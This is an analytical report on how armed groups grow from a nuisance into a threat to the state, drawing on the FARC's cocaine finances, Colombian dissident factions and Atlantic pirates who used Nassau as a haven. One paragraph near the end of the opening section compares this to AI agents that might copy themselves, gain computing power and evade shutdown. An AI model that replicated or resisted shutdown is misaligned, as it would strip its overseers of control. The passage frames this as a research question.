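# How insurgencies and criminal organizations grew from a nuisance into a threat to the state

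## When an armed group threatens a state

Insurgencies and criminal organizations are armed groups that operate outside the law, and nearly all begin much weaker than the government they face. Many stay weak. They rob, ambush or traffic for some years, until the police arrest enough members that the group breaks up or shrinks to a handful of people in hiding. A few have grown much more powerful. The FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army that fought the Colombian state from 1964 to 2016, came to govern large stretches of countryside. The Islamic State, which was close to defeat in Iraq in 2010, took the city of Mosul in 2014. The Sicilian Mafia, whose history goes back to the 1860s, influenced who held office in Palermo for decades without ever trying to take a city by force.

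Escalation is the shift from violence that ordinary policing can handle to control of territory or institutions. Historians, economists and political scientists disagree about what causes it, partly because they use "threat", "insurgent" and "cartel" to mean several different things.

### What each kind of group wants from the state

An insurgent group fights to replace a government or to rule part of its territory. It may use the same tactics as a purely terrorist organization, such as bombing a railway station. The US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012), a handbook for analysts, says that most insurgents aim to control a population or a territory, and that this aim separates them from purely terrorist organizations.

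A criminal organization is a lasting group that lives from illegal business. It usually wants the state to leave it alone, but it may still fight the state, sometimes very hard. *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, a study of cartels in Mexico, Brazil and Colombia, explains this violence as a kind of bargaining, in which traffickers threaten the officials who enforce the law while negotiating bribes with them. A trafficker who orders an attack on a police commander wants a commander who will take smaller bribes or be more reliable, and does not want to take over policing.

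A group's source of income does not determine whether it is an insurgency or a criminal organization. Insurgents also sell drugs and kidnap for ransom, and the US handbook has a class of "commercialist" insurgencies, which seek political power only as a means to wealth. Groups' aims also shift, and when a guerrilla front has fought for ten or twenty years, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it still wants to replace the government or only wants its smuggling income. The difference matters in practice because political reform offers little to people who no longer want it.

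### Nuisance and threat

In this report, an armed group is a nuisance as long as ordinary policing can handle its violence and it neither holds territory nor controls public offices. It becomes a threat to the state once it taxes people, judges their disputes or keeps the government out in some part of the country, or once it decides who governs.

Neither definition includes the number of deaths, since a group that is only a nuisance can kill many more people than one that has quietly captured a province. Attack counts can also mislead as a measure of growth. The US Government handbook warns that insurgents under pressure may attack more often, or in new places, because they are desperate to shore up support. Better signs are courts that people use instead of the official ones, or districts that officials can enter only with a large number of troops.

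Armed groups come to threaten a state through conquest or capture. In conquest, a group drives officials out of a territory and takes over their work. In capture, officials keep their posts but serve the group, which has co-opted them through money, votes, threats or shared interest. Observers can track conquest with a map and some informants, but capture is much harder to see because government offices keep running as usual.

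Many criminal organizations also govern ordinary people, which fits neither route neatly. In criminal governance, a criminal organization makes rules, settles disputes and collects taxes among people who are not its members. An essay in LASA Forum, the magazine of the Latin American Studies Association, argues for keeping this separate from corruption. The distinction is useful because a gang can govern a hillside without controlling any police, while a smuggler who controls the police chief may govern nobody. Police can usually enter the gang's hillside when they choose to, though perhaps not without a fight, and the residents still vote and pay the state's taxes. Such a gang counts as state-threatening under the definition above because it taxes residents and judges their disputes. It threatens the government's authority over those streets but may never threaten the government's survival.

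### Five rungs of a ladder

In the highlands of an invented country, eighteen men hate a new land law that lets companies buy up common pasture. Their leader is a former army sergeant, and they own some shotguns and two rifles.

An armed group must first survive. Daniel Byman, an American political scientist, calls a group of this size and ambition a proto-insurgency. His study for the Pentagon, RAND's *Understanding Proto-Insurgencies* (2007), lists four things it must do to become an insurgency. It must create a politically important identity, so that herders in the next valley think of themselves as highlanders with a common enemy. It must take up a cause that is popular outside its own ranks, and the land law may be one. It must also get the better of its rivals and find a sanctuary from the police, the army and the intelligence services. Violence can help with each task, but it also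 puts people off, since few support it.

Byman (2008), in *Understanding Proto-Insurgencies*, a journal article drawn from his longer study, counts peaceful competitors among the rivals a proto-insurgency has to beat. The sergeant's most dangerous rival may be a herders' union that wants to fight the land law in court. Byman also places the proto-insurgency before the first phase of Mao Zedong's theory of guerrilla war, which starts from a party that wants to expand. The sergeant has almost no party and cannot spare anyone to infiltrate the union.

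He also has too few guns. An excerpt from *Violent Politics*, published by the Virginia broadcaster VPM (2007), describes how groups of about twenty arm themselves by picking an isolated outpost where they can briefly outnumber the guards and taking its weapons. A few captured rifles make the next raid easier and bring in followers. The excerpt gives two likely reasons why the process stalls: the founders never acquire an air of legitimacy or leadership, and so cannot recruit, or they lack the room to move that guerrilla war needs. Both problems hampered the Irish Republican Army and the Basque separatists of ETA.

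Recruitment means getting people to join and then to stay. People join out of conviction, for pay, for protection, for revenge or because someone has frightened them. A weak group needs attacks to show recruits that it exists, but the police learn something about the group from each one. For this reason, the US handbook calls the months after the first violence the most dangerous phase for insurgents.

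Much now depends on the provincial governor. He can dismiss the raids as cattle theft, which leaves the sergeant free to organize. He can send soldiers to burn the villages that fed the raiders, which brings the sergeant recruits he could not have won himself. Or he can amend the land law, strengthen the union and let village elders, who know who the eighteen men are, help the police arrest them. Byman's study and the US handbook both rank the government's reaction as often, or perhaps, the most important factor at this stage. These rankings are judgements based on comparing many cases, not statistical estimates. Both works were also written to advise governments, which may be one reason they rank a factor that governments can change so highly.

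The second rung is a base, or safe haven, where a group can rest, store supplies, train and plan with little risk of attack or arrest. It can lie inside the country or across a border. Byman, Chalk and colleagues, in *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, call a safe haven essential to the success of any guerrilla movement. That may be too broad, because urban insurgents have lived in small cells scattered through a city with no haven to retreat to, although such cells find it harder to win a mass following.

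Armed groups find havens where state capacity is weak or absent. State capacity is a government's ability to police, tax, judge and gather information across its territory, and it can be high in a capital and close to zero two days' walk away. The Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan had a haven in the Ferghana Valley, where Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan meet, without needing any of their governments to offer it. Byman notes that none of the three could police the area well. A neighbouring state may also shelter a group on purpose, and add money and training. These patrons often try to control the group in return, and sometimes to weaken it. Suppose the sergeant is lucky, and over the ridge is a foreign border district whose garrison seldom leaves its barracks.

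The third rung is regular income. Full-time fighters need to eat every day, so the group needs steadier revenue than a bank raid provides. It may come from sympathizers abroad, legal businesses, extortion that the group calls a revolutionary tax, or a lootable resource. Lootable resources are valuable goods that a few people can extract or tax without heavy equipment, such as coca, gems or gold from a river bed. The sergeant finds forty gold diggers on a river and takes a tenth of what they wash out. He can now pay men to leave their herds, and his force begins to divide into part-time village guards and a smaller mobile band that goes where he sends it. Groups can grow very large this way. By the end of the 1980s Hizballah, a Lebanese Shia movement that took shape after the Israeli invasion of 1982, had some 5,000 fighters and as many reservists, according to one estimate that Byman cites.

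On the fourth rung the group rules civilians, and it grows from a nuisance into a threat to the state. The sergeant's men settle the diggers' quarrels over claims. The group, which began by charging a fee on gold, now charges every truck. It opens a court, then a clinic, and the government's tax collector stops coming after someone shoots at his car. Analysts call this a shadow government, and they call the district a no-go area when only large formations of troops can still operate there. The sergeant doesn't need everyone in the district to like him, because fear will keep many people from talking to the police. Without information from its citizens, the state loses a good part of its capacity there.

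In the fifth stage, the armed group challenges the central government. If the sergeant still wants what he wanted at the start, he moves on the provincial capital. The warning signs are desertions from the army, plots among the officers, wealthy families leaving the country and a government that suddenly wants to negotiate. But the gold may have changed his aim from conquering the state to capturing it. In that case he keeps his men at home, bribes the mining inspector and then the inspector's superior, and finances a candidate for governor. He never proclaims a new government, but within a few years no one governs the highlands without his consent.

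Real groups do not progress so neatly. Some skip a stage, some fall back, and some stay at one stage for decades as what the US handbook calls "low-level security nuisances". The handbook counts at least 130 insurgent conflicts since the Second World War, though other counts come close to 300. Of those that had ended, about 36 percent ended in victory for the insurgents, after some ten years on average. About the same share ended in victory for the government, after almost twelve years, and nearly 28 percent had a mixed outcome, mostly a compromise. The two dozen or so still going on in late 2011 had lasted more than 21 years on average. Insurgents do surprisingly well in these figures, but the count includes only groups that had already become insurgencies and leaves out would-be insurgents whom the police arrested early on.

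### The rival explanations

Seven explanations compete for the cases in which a group did climb:

- A group grows when it finds income that the state cannot cut off, as the FARC did in the cocaine trade.
- What counts is a place that nobody can or will raid, such as the harbour of Nassau in the Bahamas, where Atlantic pirates gathered between about 1713 and 1718.
- Politicians and policemen find the group useful and protect it, which is the usual account of the Sicilian Mafia.
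- Repression of the wrong design provokes escalation, because a trafficker who faces the same punishment whether or not he kills has little reason to hold back; the standard example is the Medellín cartel's war on the Colombian state from 1984 to 1993.
- Organization decides the matter, since rules, dues and discipline let a group outlast its leaders and even grow inside prisons, as the Primeiro Comando da Capital has done in Brazil since 1993.
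- Governments notice too late, as Iraq and its allies did with the Islamic State between 2010 and 2014.
- The famous cases are exceptions, which writers chose because they grew, and many forgotten groups had the same money, havens and friends.

Several of these explanations can be true of one country at once, which makes them hard to test. According to a summary of the political scientist Benjamin Lessing's work by InSight Crime, a news site on organized crime in the Americas, traffickers under Mexico's old one-party system faced no repression if they paid their bribes and avoided bloodshed. Democratization began to break up those arrangements in the 1990s, and traffickers turned increasingly to violence. President Felipe Calderón, who took office in 2006, responded with a campaign against all of them without distinction, which encouraged them to fight back. The loss of the old arrangements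 fits the explanation based on protection by officials, and Calderón's campaign fits the one based on badly designed repression, so the sequence of events alone is not enough to decide between them.

AI researchers have taken up this question because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, may one day be able to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this rogue replication. The researchers want to know whether a population of such agents would remain a nuisance or grow into a threat, as some insurgencies have.

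An ownerless AI agent is an AI system that keeps running and acting with no person or organization in control of it or answerable for it. The legal scholar Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, uses a broader category, AI that nobody can trace to an owner, whether because of carelessness, deliberate concealment or the system's own unplanned behaviour. This includes agents whose owners are only hiding, such as a man who runs an agent under a false name but still controls it and can switch it off.

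## Money as the cause: the FARC and the cocaine trade

*Beyond greed and grievance*, by the economists Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009), starts from what a rebellion requires, while most explanations start from what the rebels are angry about. It argues that many people have reasons to rebel but few can, because a rebel army needs a great deal of money and has to survive the government's attempts to destroy it. The paper's "feasibility hypothesis" is that rebellion will occur wherever it is financially and militarily feasible.

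Rebel armies are expensive to run. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in the northeast of Sri Lanka, spent an estimated $200 million to $350 million a year, or 20 to 34 percent of the region's output. Britain's Conservative Party, a rich party then in opposition, spent about $50 million a year, or 0.002 percent of British GDP. Donations can support a party but usually not a rebel army, so Collier and colleagues doubt that protest simply turns into rebellion as people get angrier. The better a government polices its territory, the larger a rebel force has to be to survive there, and the more it has to earn.

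The hypothesis does not specify why rebels fight. The first organization to exploit an opening brings its own agenda, which may be political, religious or commercial, and the income can later change that agenda. Collier and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, who found that where loot is available, people who want it join, and over time getting it becomes an aim of the whole organization.

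Collier and Hoeffler, in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, had already compared the civil wars of 1960 to 1999 and found that the usual measures of grievance explained little about where wars broke out, while economic measures explained considerably more. But economic measures are ambiguous, because poverty can make people both angry and cheap to recruit. The 2009 study therefore relies on cases where motive is easier to set aside. Former French colonies in Africa had less than a third of the expected risk of civil war in the decades when French troops were ready to defend their governments, and the troops' presence is unlikely to have made people there more content. The economists call their evidence "not decisive", though they think it points clearly towards feasibility.

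They count a conflict as a civil war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle in a single year. Their list has Colombia at war from 1984 to 1993 and again from 1998. The FARC's first twenty years fall below that threshold, so its history can help show whether money turned the conflict into a civil war.

### A small army with a large plan

The FARC had a rural following well before it had any cocaine money. *Guerrilla y población civil*, a study by the historian Aguilera Peña for Colombia's National Centre for Historical Memory, draws on the guerrillas' internal papers. It traces the FARC to communist peasants who formed armed self-defence groups from 1949 on, during a bloody conflict between the Liberal and Conservative parties. The FARC emerged from these groups in 1964. Until 1978 it fought little, took direction from the Communist Party and even asked the government to do more in the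 districts where the guerrillas had influence. Its members won over farmers by opening paths, repairing houses and bringing in water through bamboo channels.

In 1978 the FARC's leaders decided to build a national force that would seek out the army instead of waiting to ambush it, but their middle-ranking commanders did not carry this out. The leaders tried again at the Seventh Conference in May 1982 and adopted a plan for taking power. The main force would gather in the eastern range of the Andes, near Bogotá, and join an uprising in the capital. The conference ordered the 16 existing fronts, as the FARC called its regional units, to split into 25, even where that left a front with fewer than 50 fighters. It also told the leadership to keep looking for weapons abroad, planned courses for 200 future commanders and called for 15,000 fighters within two years.

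The ambition itself seems to have owed little to coca. The FARC's leaders believed a revolution was beginning. The Sandinistas had taken power in Nicaragua in 1979, guerrillas were on the offensive in El Salvador, and in Colombia President Julio César Turbay's government had discredited itself by arresting more than 82,000 people under a security decree.

### The coca tax

Coca had meanwhile spread through Caquetá, Guaviare and other lowland departments, where settlers farmed without land titles and seldom saw an official. Traffickers' gunmen dominated some of these districts and sometimes murdered labourers who came to collect their wages. The FARC fought and defeated the gunmen in Guaviare. In the coca districts it controlled, the FARC backed sales of the crop, regulated prices and usually made farmers plant three hectares of food for each hectare of coca. In some places it banned employers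 from paying their workers in *bazuco*, a crude smokable cocaine. In the Caguán region it used a levy on beer to pay schoolteachers and a nurse.

The FARC's leadership at first objected to taxing growers. Argemiro Martínez, who commanded the 3rd Front in Caquetá, had charged them 80 pesos per gram of half-processed cocaine. The 1982 conference accused him of punishing poor farmers to the benefit of big exporters, and of refusing to send the leadership its share. Martínez hid in Bogotá, accepted a government amnesty and died soon afterwards. According to the FARC leader Jacobo Arenas, Martínez's trafficker friends killed him for 350 million pesos.

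The conference kept the coca levies but put them under central control. The main levy was the *gramaje*, a tax of about 10 to 15 percent on each sale of coca paste or base. Traffickers paid separately for guards at their laboratories and for help getting loaded planes out.

Colombian military intelligence counted 1,500 FARC members in 1983, 3,050 in 1985 and 3,640 in 1986. By 1991 the FARC had 5,800 fighters in 48 fronts. Money can explain only part of this growth. Of the 33 fronts that existed in 1987, 15 were in departments with a lot of coca, but 18 were elsewhere, some near old communist strongholds. A truce with the government, which began in May 1984, also gave the FARC time to recruit and spread.

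The FARC's failure to meet its own targets is better evidence that money mattered. Its 1982 plan called for 15,000 fighters within two years, but in 1985 it had about a fifth of that. It reached 15,000 only in the later 1990s, after taxing coca for more than ten years. The FARC apparently wanted to grow long before it had the money to do so.

Kidnapping was the FARC's second-largest source of income. Aguilera Peña attributes 537 kidnappings to the group between 1979 and 1990, or about 45 a year, more than half of them from 1987 on. Kidnapping then became far more common. In September 2025 Colombia's special peace tribunal sentenced seven former FARC leaders for kidnappings between 1993 and 2012. *Diez años del Acuerdo de Paz con las Farc* (Alvarado Ríos and Morón, 2026) puts the number of acts against victims in that case at 21,396, or more than 1,000 a year. The two counts use different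 methods, and the FARC held some captives to exchange for prisoners rather than for ransom, but the increase is too large to be explained by these differences.

### What the money bought

Fronts kept part of what they collected and owed a quota to the Secretariat, the FARC's top command, so in principle a front in a coca district could pay for rifles and training in one without coca. The FARC also budgeted for growth. According to the news site Colombia Reports, the group wanted to raise $56 million for an army of 18,000 and estimated that an army of 32,000, planned for 1992 to 1994, would cost $200 million.

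In the 1980s, FARC guerrillas attacking a town would typically shoot at the police post for some hours, then rob the farm bank, burn the mortgage papers and force the residents to listen to a speech. By the second half of the 1990s, they could gather much larger forces and attack whole army units. In August 1996 they overran the army base at Las Delicias, in Putumayo. In March 1998 they destroyed most of a counter-guerrilla battalion at El Billar, in Caquetá, and that November they seized Mitú, the capital of the Vaupés department, and held it for several days.

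The army's weakness contributed to these defeats as much as the guerrillas' income did. The US State Department's intelligence assessment *Colombia* (January 1998) described a "strategic stalemate" in which the army mostly guarded towns and oilfields and left the initiative to the guerrillas. The army lacked good intelligence, reliable communications and aircraft to move troops, so an isolated garrison could not count on help arriving in time, and the FARC could choose which garrison to attack.

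The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was gloomier, warning in a November 1997 report that the guerrillas could defeat Colombia's military within five years unless the government regained legitimacy and drastically restructured its forces. Farah (1998) described the report in a Washington Post article, *Colombian Rebels Seen Winning War*. The DIA put the FARC at about 15,000 members and the ELN, a smaller Marxist guerrilla group, at about 5,000. Colombia had 120,000 men in uniform, but only 20,000 were equipped and ready for combat, which gave it a ratio of one to one against the guerrillas when standard doctrine called for ten to one. The DIA also believed that the guerrillas had used drug money to buy surface-to-air missiles and heavy weapons from the former Soviet Union. Officials told Farah that guerrillas were active in close to 700 municipalities, up from 173 ten years earlier.

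Andrés Pastrana, who became president in August 1998, negotiated with the FARC. He withdrew the army and police from five municipalities in the southeast, an area about the size of Switzerland, which the FARC ran as a demilitarized zone until the talks collapsed in February 2002. Aguilera Peña argues that the FARC hoped to use the talks to win recognition as a belligerent power and to prepare a new stage of the war, although he doesn't think the government negotiated in good faith either. The FARC is usually estimated to have had 16,000 to 20,000 fighters around 2000.

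### How much did the FARC earn?

Estimates of the FARC's income in the 1990s differ widely. Nobody outside the group knew its income, and its own leaders may not have known it exactly, since front commanders could hide what they took.

| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian government, lower figure, in Aguilera Peña | FARC drug income per year, 1993–94 | $20–30 million |
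| Colombian government, higher figure, in Aguilera Peña | FARC drug income per year, 1993–94 | $78.3 million |
| US and Colombian intelligence officials, in Farah | Drug income of the FARC and the ELN together, 1998 | "tens of millions" of dollars |
| FARC war plan, in Colombia Reports | Cost of 18,000 fighters | $56 million |
| FARC war plan, in Colombia Reports | Cost of 32,000 fighters | $200 million |

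Estimates of the FARC's drug income probably differ partly because analysts count different things. The Transnational Institute's *The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) and the Illicit Drug Trade* describes the guerrillas' role as mainly taxing illicit crops. An analyst who counts only that tax will get a much lower figure than one who also counts the fees for laboratories and flights. The FARC's role also changed during the 1990s, when it moved from taxing the coca paste trade to taking part in it.

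The estimates were also politically charged. In Washington, people who called the FARC a "narcoguerrilla" wanted anti-drug aid to be used in the war against it, and a high estimate helped their case. The FARC denied in the 1980s that it lived on drugs at all.

The two government figures lead to different conclusions about whether cocaine could have paid for the FARC's army. If the FARC's $56 million was a yearly budget, a fighter cost about $3,100 a year. At that rate, the drug income in the lower estimate would have paid for 6,400 to 9,600 fighters, and the income in the higher estimate for about 25,000. The FARC of the late 1990s could therefore have lived entirely on the drug income of 1993–94 if the higher estimate is right, but if the lower one is, ransoms, the levy on cattle and the tax on gold would have had to pay for much of its army. Aguilera Peña ranks drugs first among the FARC's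 sources of income, which is consistent with either figure.

### Why the FARC shrank

The FARC's growth frightened the government and many better-off Colombians into supporting a different kind of army. Pastrana began to modernize the armed forces while he was still negotiating. The Heritage Foundation's *Tread Cautiously in Colombia's Civil War* puts US anti-drug aid at $100 million in 1997 and $289 million under Pastrana. From 2000 the United States also helped to pay for Plan Colombia, which combined aid to the army and police with coca eradication. Paramilitary groups also attacked the FARC and its supposed supporters. The CIA's *Colombia* (1997) had already described these groups as growing because the army could not contain the guerrillas.

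With more aircraft and more professional soldiers, the army could reach a battle quickly and keep fighting. The large columns that had won at El Billar became easy to hit from the air, so the FARC went back to small units and sabotage. Under President Álvaro Uribe, who took office in 2002, the army broke up the ring of fronts the FARC had been building around Bogotá, and from 2004 an offensive called Plan Patriota took territory in the south. By official figures, about 20,000 members left the FARC after 2002. Quartz's *A brief look back at 50 years of FARC* reports that the guerrillas held their ninth conference online in 2007 to avoid capture. A much smaller FARC entered peace talks in 2012 and signed an accord with the government in November 2016.

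This decline is hard to explain if cocaine money made the FARC strong, because the cocaine trade continued after the FARC's peak. Eradication cut the coca crop for a time but never came close to ending the trade. One answer is that the FARC's share of the money fell. Aguilera Peña notes that when the guerrillas lost territory to the army, they also lost much of their revenue, since they could only tax coca where they had men. But on this account, the army's advance caused the loss of income.

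Collier and colleagues have a second answer. Their hypothesis requires a rebellion to be feasible militarily as well as financially, and Plan Colombia made the FARC's rebellion much less feasible militarily. I find this persuasive, but it makes money only one of two conditions. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because an analyst can judge whether a rebellion was feasible by whether it grew. To avoid this, the analyst would have to measure the army's strength and the rebels' income separately, before knowing who won.

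The FARC survived as a small rebellion for almost two decades without coca. The economists' hypothesis can accommodate this because the rebellion was too small to count as a civil war in their data. But the FARC's peasant following from those years gave it experienced commanders and some standing among farmers by the time coca arrived. A gang with the same income but no such history might have taxed the growers without forming an army, as the traffickers' gunmen did in Guaviare.

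Grievance also played a larger part than the feasibility hypothesis allows. In 1985, during the truce, the FARC helped found a legal party, the Unión Patriótica. Right-wing groups and traffickers murdered so many of its members that Aguilera Peña calls it an extermination. He argues that after this the FARC firmly decided to fight until final victory. He treats drug income as one of several causes of the FARC's rise in the 1990s, along with those murders, a weak state, rural poverty and the political crisis under President Ernesto Samper.

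### Ten years after the accord

After the accord, most of the FARC's fighters gave up their weapons, but the coca remained, and the state still barely governed many districts. If money and weak policing are the main reasons armed groups grow, new groups should have appeared in the same places.

Some FARC members rejected the peace accord or later returned to arms, and they recruited others. Colombia's military counted 10,569 members of these dissident groups in July 2026, according to Infobae's *Fuerzas Militares de Colombia le expusieron a EE. UU. la radiografía* (2026). They belong to four factions. The largest, led by a commander known as Iván Mordisco, has 4,511 members. A faction led by a commander known as Calarcá has 3,002, the Coordinadora Nacional Ejército Bolivariano has 2,463 and the Segunda Marquetalia has 593. The dissidents are strongest in the south and southwest, including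 Caquetá, Guaviare, Meta and Putumayo, where the FARC had many of its coca fronts in the 1980s.

Alvarado Ríos and Morón write of more than 10,000 armed men, but that is too high if the military's count is right. The military's total includes support networks, and only 6,804 of the dissidents carry arms. The figures for the four factions add up to slightly more, about 7,000. Both numbers are less than half the number of fighters the FARC had around 2000.

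But the three largest factions grew by 22 to 25 percent during 2025, according to an earlier official count in Infobae's *Indepaz reveló cifras de crecimiento de grupos criminales en Colombia* (2026). Other armed groups in Colombia have grown as well. The Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian research institute, counted 27,121 members of all armed groups in the country in December 2025 and dates the upward trend to 2018, according to Caracol Radio's *Combatientes en Colombia aumentan a 27 mil* (2026).

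Cocaine money may not be the only reason. Vargas Rueda (2026) writes in *El informe que deberá tener presente De la Espriella* that the growth was probably triggered in part by "Paz Total", President Gustavo Petro's failed policy of negotiating with the armed groups. But Petro took office only in 2022, so his policy cannot explain the first four years of growth. The dissidents also inherited commanders, weapons and smuggling contacts from the FARC, so they are a poor example of a rebellion that money created from nothing. Their case does show that a peace accord with one group did not keep others from collecting the income that group gave up.

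## Safe havens as the cause: Atlantic pirates and the Bahamas

Colombia's new armed groups have grown in districts where the old ones had rested and recruited, and one school of thought holds that such safe havens matter more than money. Every armed group loses people to death, arrest, illness and desertion, and its equipment wears out. A group that can rest, repair, sell its loot and recruit in safety replaces what it loses; otherwise, its losses wear it down even if it wins most of its fights. Analysts have made this argument about the Somali coast, where pirates held ships for ransom, and about the Islamic State's use of Syria.

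The Atlantic pirates of 1716 to 1726 are a good test of the argument, because they had one large haven, the harbour of Nassau in the Bahamas, and lost it in July 1718. If piracy depended on the haven, it should have declined soon afterwards.

### Sailors without work

Britain fought France and Spain from 1702 to 1713 partly with privateers, who sailed private warships under a Crown licence to rob enemy ships. They kept about 80 percent of what they took, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The peace ended their licences, and the Royal Navy shrank from 49,860 men in 1712 to 13,475 in 1714.

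Merchants had wartime stocks to move, so some of these men found work at first. But trade slumped in late 1715. Rediker's *Villains of All Nations* reports that merchant seamen earned 45 to 55 shillings a month in 1707 and only half that a few years later. Food got worse and discipline got harsher. Many people saw piracy coming, and a group of Virginia merchants warned the Admiralty about it as early as 1713.

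The Bahamas were also close to a wrecked Spanish treasure fleet. On 31 July 1715 a hurricane destroyed ten of the fleet's eleven ships off Florida, according to Boydell & Brewer's *Suppressing Piracy in the Early Eighteenth Century*. Some of the men who later gathered at Nassau began by raiding the crews salvaging the wrecks.

### What crews found at Nassau

The Crown was neither defending nor governing the Bahamas when pirates began arriving by the hundreds in 1716. James Logan, a Philadelphia merchant, estimated in 1717 that 1,500 pirates were active and that 800 of them were based on New Providence, the island where Nassau stands.

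The Bahamas lay near busy shipping routes, and their shallow waters kept large warships out. Admiral Edward Vernon compared sending a big naval ship after a pirate to sending "a Cow after a Hare". Crews could get fresh water, turtle and fish there. They also needed a safe place to clean their ships, because weed and worms attacked wooden hulls in warm water. To scrape a hull, the crew had to unload the ship and tip it on its side, which left them nearly helpless for days. At Nassau they could do this among friends, sell some of their plunder and find men looking for a ship.

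The early crews included many former privateers, who at first claimed to attack only the French and Spanish. But in 1717 Benjamin Hornigold's crew removed him as captain because he refused to rob English ships, which were the most numerous in those waters and often the richest.

In *An-arrgh-chy*, the economist Leeson (2007) argues that pirates needed rules because no court would settle their quarrels or stop a captain from cheating them. Crews elected their captain, and removing one was quite normal. The captain had full command in a chase or a fight, but the majority decided everything else. Crews also elected a quartermaster to protect the men's interests against the captain. At the start of a voyage, the men agreed to written articles that set out punishments and the division of plunder. In the articles of Bartholomew Roberts's crew, which Captain Charles Johnson printed in 1724, the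 captain and the quartermaster get two shares each and an ordinary man gets one.

Leeson treats these rules as an efficient way to run a robbery, while Rediker sees them as the sailors' response to brutal merchant captains. Both may be right, and in either case the rules applied wherever the ship sailed, so a crew could stay organized after losing its harbour.

### Rediker's counts

Rediker has estimated the number of pirates twice, first in an article, *Under the Banner of King Death* (1981), and then in his book.

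| Years | Pirates, in the article | Pirates, in the book |
|---|---|---|
| 1716–18 | 1,800–2,400 | 1,500–2,000 |
| 1719–22 | 1,500–2,000 | 1,800–2,400 |
| 1723–26 | 1,000–1,500, falling to under 200 | 1,000, falling to under 200 |
| Whole decade | 4,500–5,500 | about 4,000 |

The article puts the peak before or around the fall of Nassau and the book puts it afterwards, so these numbers cannot show whether losing the harbour reduced piracy. The book's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If they are counts of the men at sea at any one time, 4,000 pirates must have served more than three years each, but Rediker says the typical pirate lasted only a year or two.

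Rediker estimates that pirates captured more than 2,400 ships. Roberts's crew alone took over 400 between 1719 and 1722. But about 1,400 of the total comes from assuming that some seventy lesser captains took 20 ships each. Rediker's firmer evidence is a sample of 545 captures, with the most in 1717, 1718, 1720 and 1722. The pirates had already lost Nassau by the last two of those years.

Colonial and British authorities hanged hundreds of pirates during the decade. The two highest yearly counts are 110 in 1718 and 148 in 1722.

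### A crew's growth and losses

Most pirates joined from captured ships. The pirates' quartermaster asked the merchant crew who wanted to join, and some volunteers begged the pirates to pretend to force them, so that they would have a defence in court. Rediker thinks about one pirate in five started out in a mutiny instead, which by his totals leaves some 3,200 men who joined from 2,400 captured ships, or about 1.3 per ship. The number was sometimes much higher. Edward England's crew took nine ships off Africa in the spring of 1719, and 55 of their 143 seamen joined, about six per ship.

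The table shows a year in the life of a crew of 80, close to the average in Rediker's article, under three sets of conditions. The number of recruits per captured ship comes from the figures above, but the other numbers are invented.

| | With a harbour | No harbour | No harbour, eager recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships captured | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Recruits per ship | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6 |
| Recruits from ships | 26 | 20 | 90 |
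| Recruits ashore | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Men lost | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Crew after a year | 100 | 60 | 130 |

In the first two columns, the crew grows if it has a harbour and shrinks if it doesn't. After three years at the same rates, it would have 156 men with a harbour and 34 without one. The crew in the third column has no harbour but grows faster than the crew with one, because so many captured sailors want to join.

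At least one real crew resembled the third column, taking from its victims almost everything a haven would have provided. *From the Caribbean to Craignish* (Wilson 2018) follows thirteen men who mutinied on a small trading sloop, the *Buck*, in September 1718, two months after Nassau fell. Howell Davis became their captain. They robbed coastal vessels near Hispaniola for supplies, then captured a larger ship in the Cape Verde Islands and a better one off Africa. By the second half of 1719, the crew had 100 to 130 men and about 32 guns, up from six. Under Roberts, who took over when Davis died, they captured a Portuguese treasure ship with plunder worth £16,000 to £18,000.

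### How the empire suppressed them

In September 1717 King George I offered a pardon to pirates who surrendered, and rewards to anyone who captured those who did not. More than 200 accepted the pardon at Nassau in the spring of 1718, when a naval captain brought the news. Many soon went back to robbery, including some of the *Buck* mutineers. Even so, the offer divided the pirates at Nassau before Britain tried to take the port.

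Woodes Rogers, a former privateer captain, arrived as governor in July 1718 with warships and soldiers. Charles Vane, who had refused the pardon, sent a burning ship towards Rogers's fleet and escaped, but most of the other pirates submitted or left. That December Rogers hanged eight men, with a hundred soldiers guarding the gallows in case the crowd tried to free them. One of them, Daniel Macarty, said that "many brave fellows" on the island would once have rescued him.

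The pirates who left went to the Carolinas, the smaller Caribbean islands and West Africa. The navy was slow to follow. Merchants complained that its captains preferred trading to fighting, and in 1721 Parliament ordered naval ships to stop trading and chase pirates. By then slave traders were lobbying hardest. Humphrey Morice, a London slave trader who had lost ships to pirates, compiled lists of captures and used his political connections to get warships sent to Africa. A squadron under Challoner Ogle sailed in February 1721. A year later one of its ships, HMS *Swallow*, defeated Roberts's two ships within a week. Roberts died in the second fight, and the navy took more than 250 prisoners.

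A law of 1700 allowed officials to try pirates overseas, without a jury, instead of shipping them to London. Admiralty courts could now hang pirates quickly in places where other sailors would see it, such as Boston, Charleston and Jamaica. At Cape Coast Castle, a slave-trading fort in what is now Ghana, a court condemned 52 of Roberts's men, and the authorities displayed some of the bodies in chains along the coast. Vernon thought that hangings had made the sailors in Jamaica behave much better. But after Boston hanged members of one crew in 1717, other pirates vowed to take revenge by killing any New Englander they captured.

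The market for stolen goods shrank as well. Under the act of 1721, people who helped pirates could be put to death, and by then few merchants in the main ports would deal with them. Pirates had no way to sell a large cargo of sugar, tobacco or slaves. But some trade moved to places with no officials. Wilson finds that British traders in Sierra Leone sent boats out to pirate ships and brought back goods and liquor. Wilson also cites a governor of Bermuda who complained that islanders who claimed to be raking salt were really meeting pirates.

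### Which step mattered most

The naval campaign off Africa probably did the most to end piracy. The steep decline came after 1722, when joining a pirate crew had become riskier. Sailors' lives had not improved, and there were still plenty of poor seamen to recruit because the slump in trade lasted into the 1730s and the navy was still small. Hanging seems to have deterred sailors only once warships were catching whole crews. Captures had peaked again in 1720, even after the many executions of 1718.

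In the early 1720s fewer captured sailors volunteered, so pirates forced more of them to join. Some of these forced men killed their captain, John Phillips, in 1724, and others captured theirs, William Fly, in 1726.

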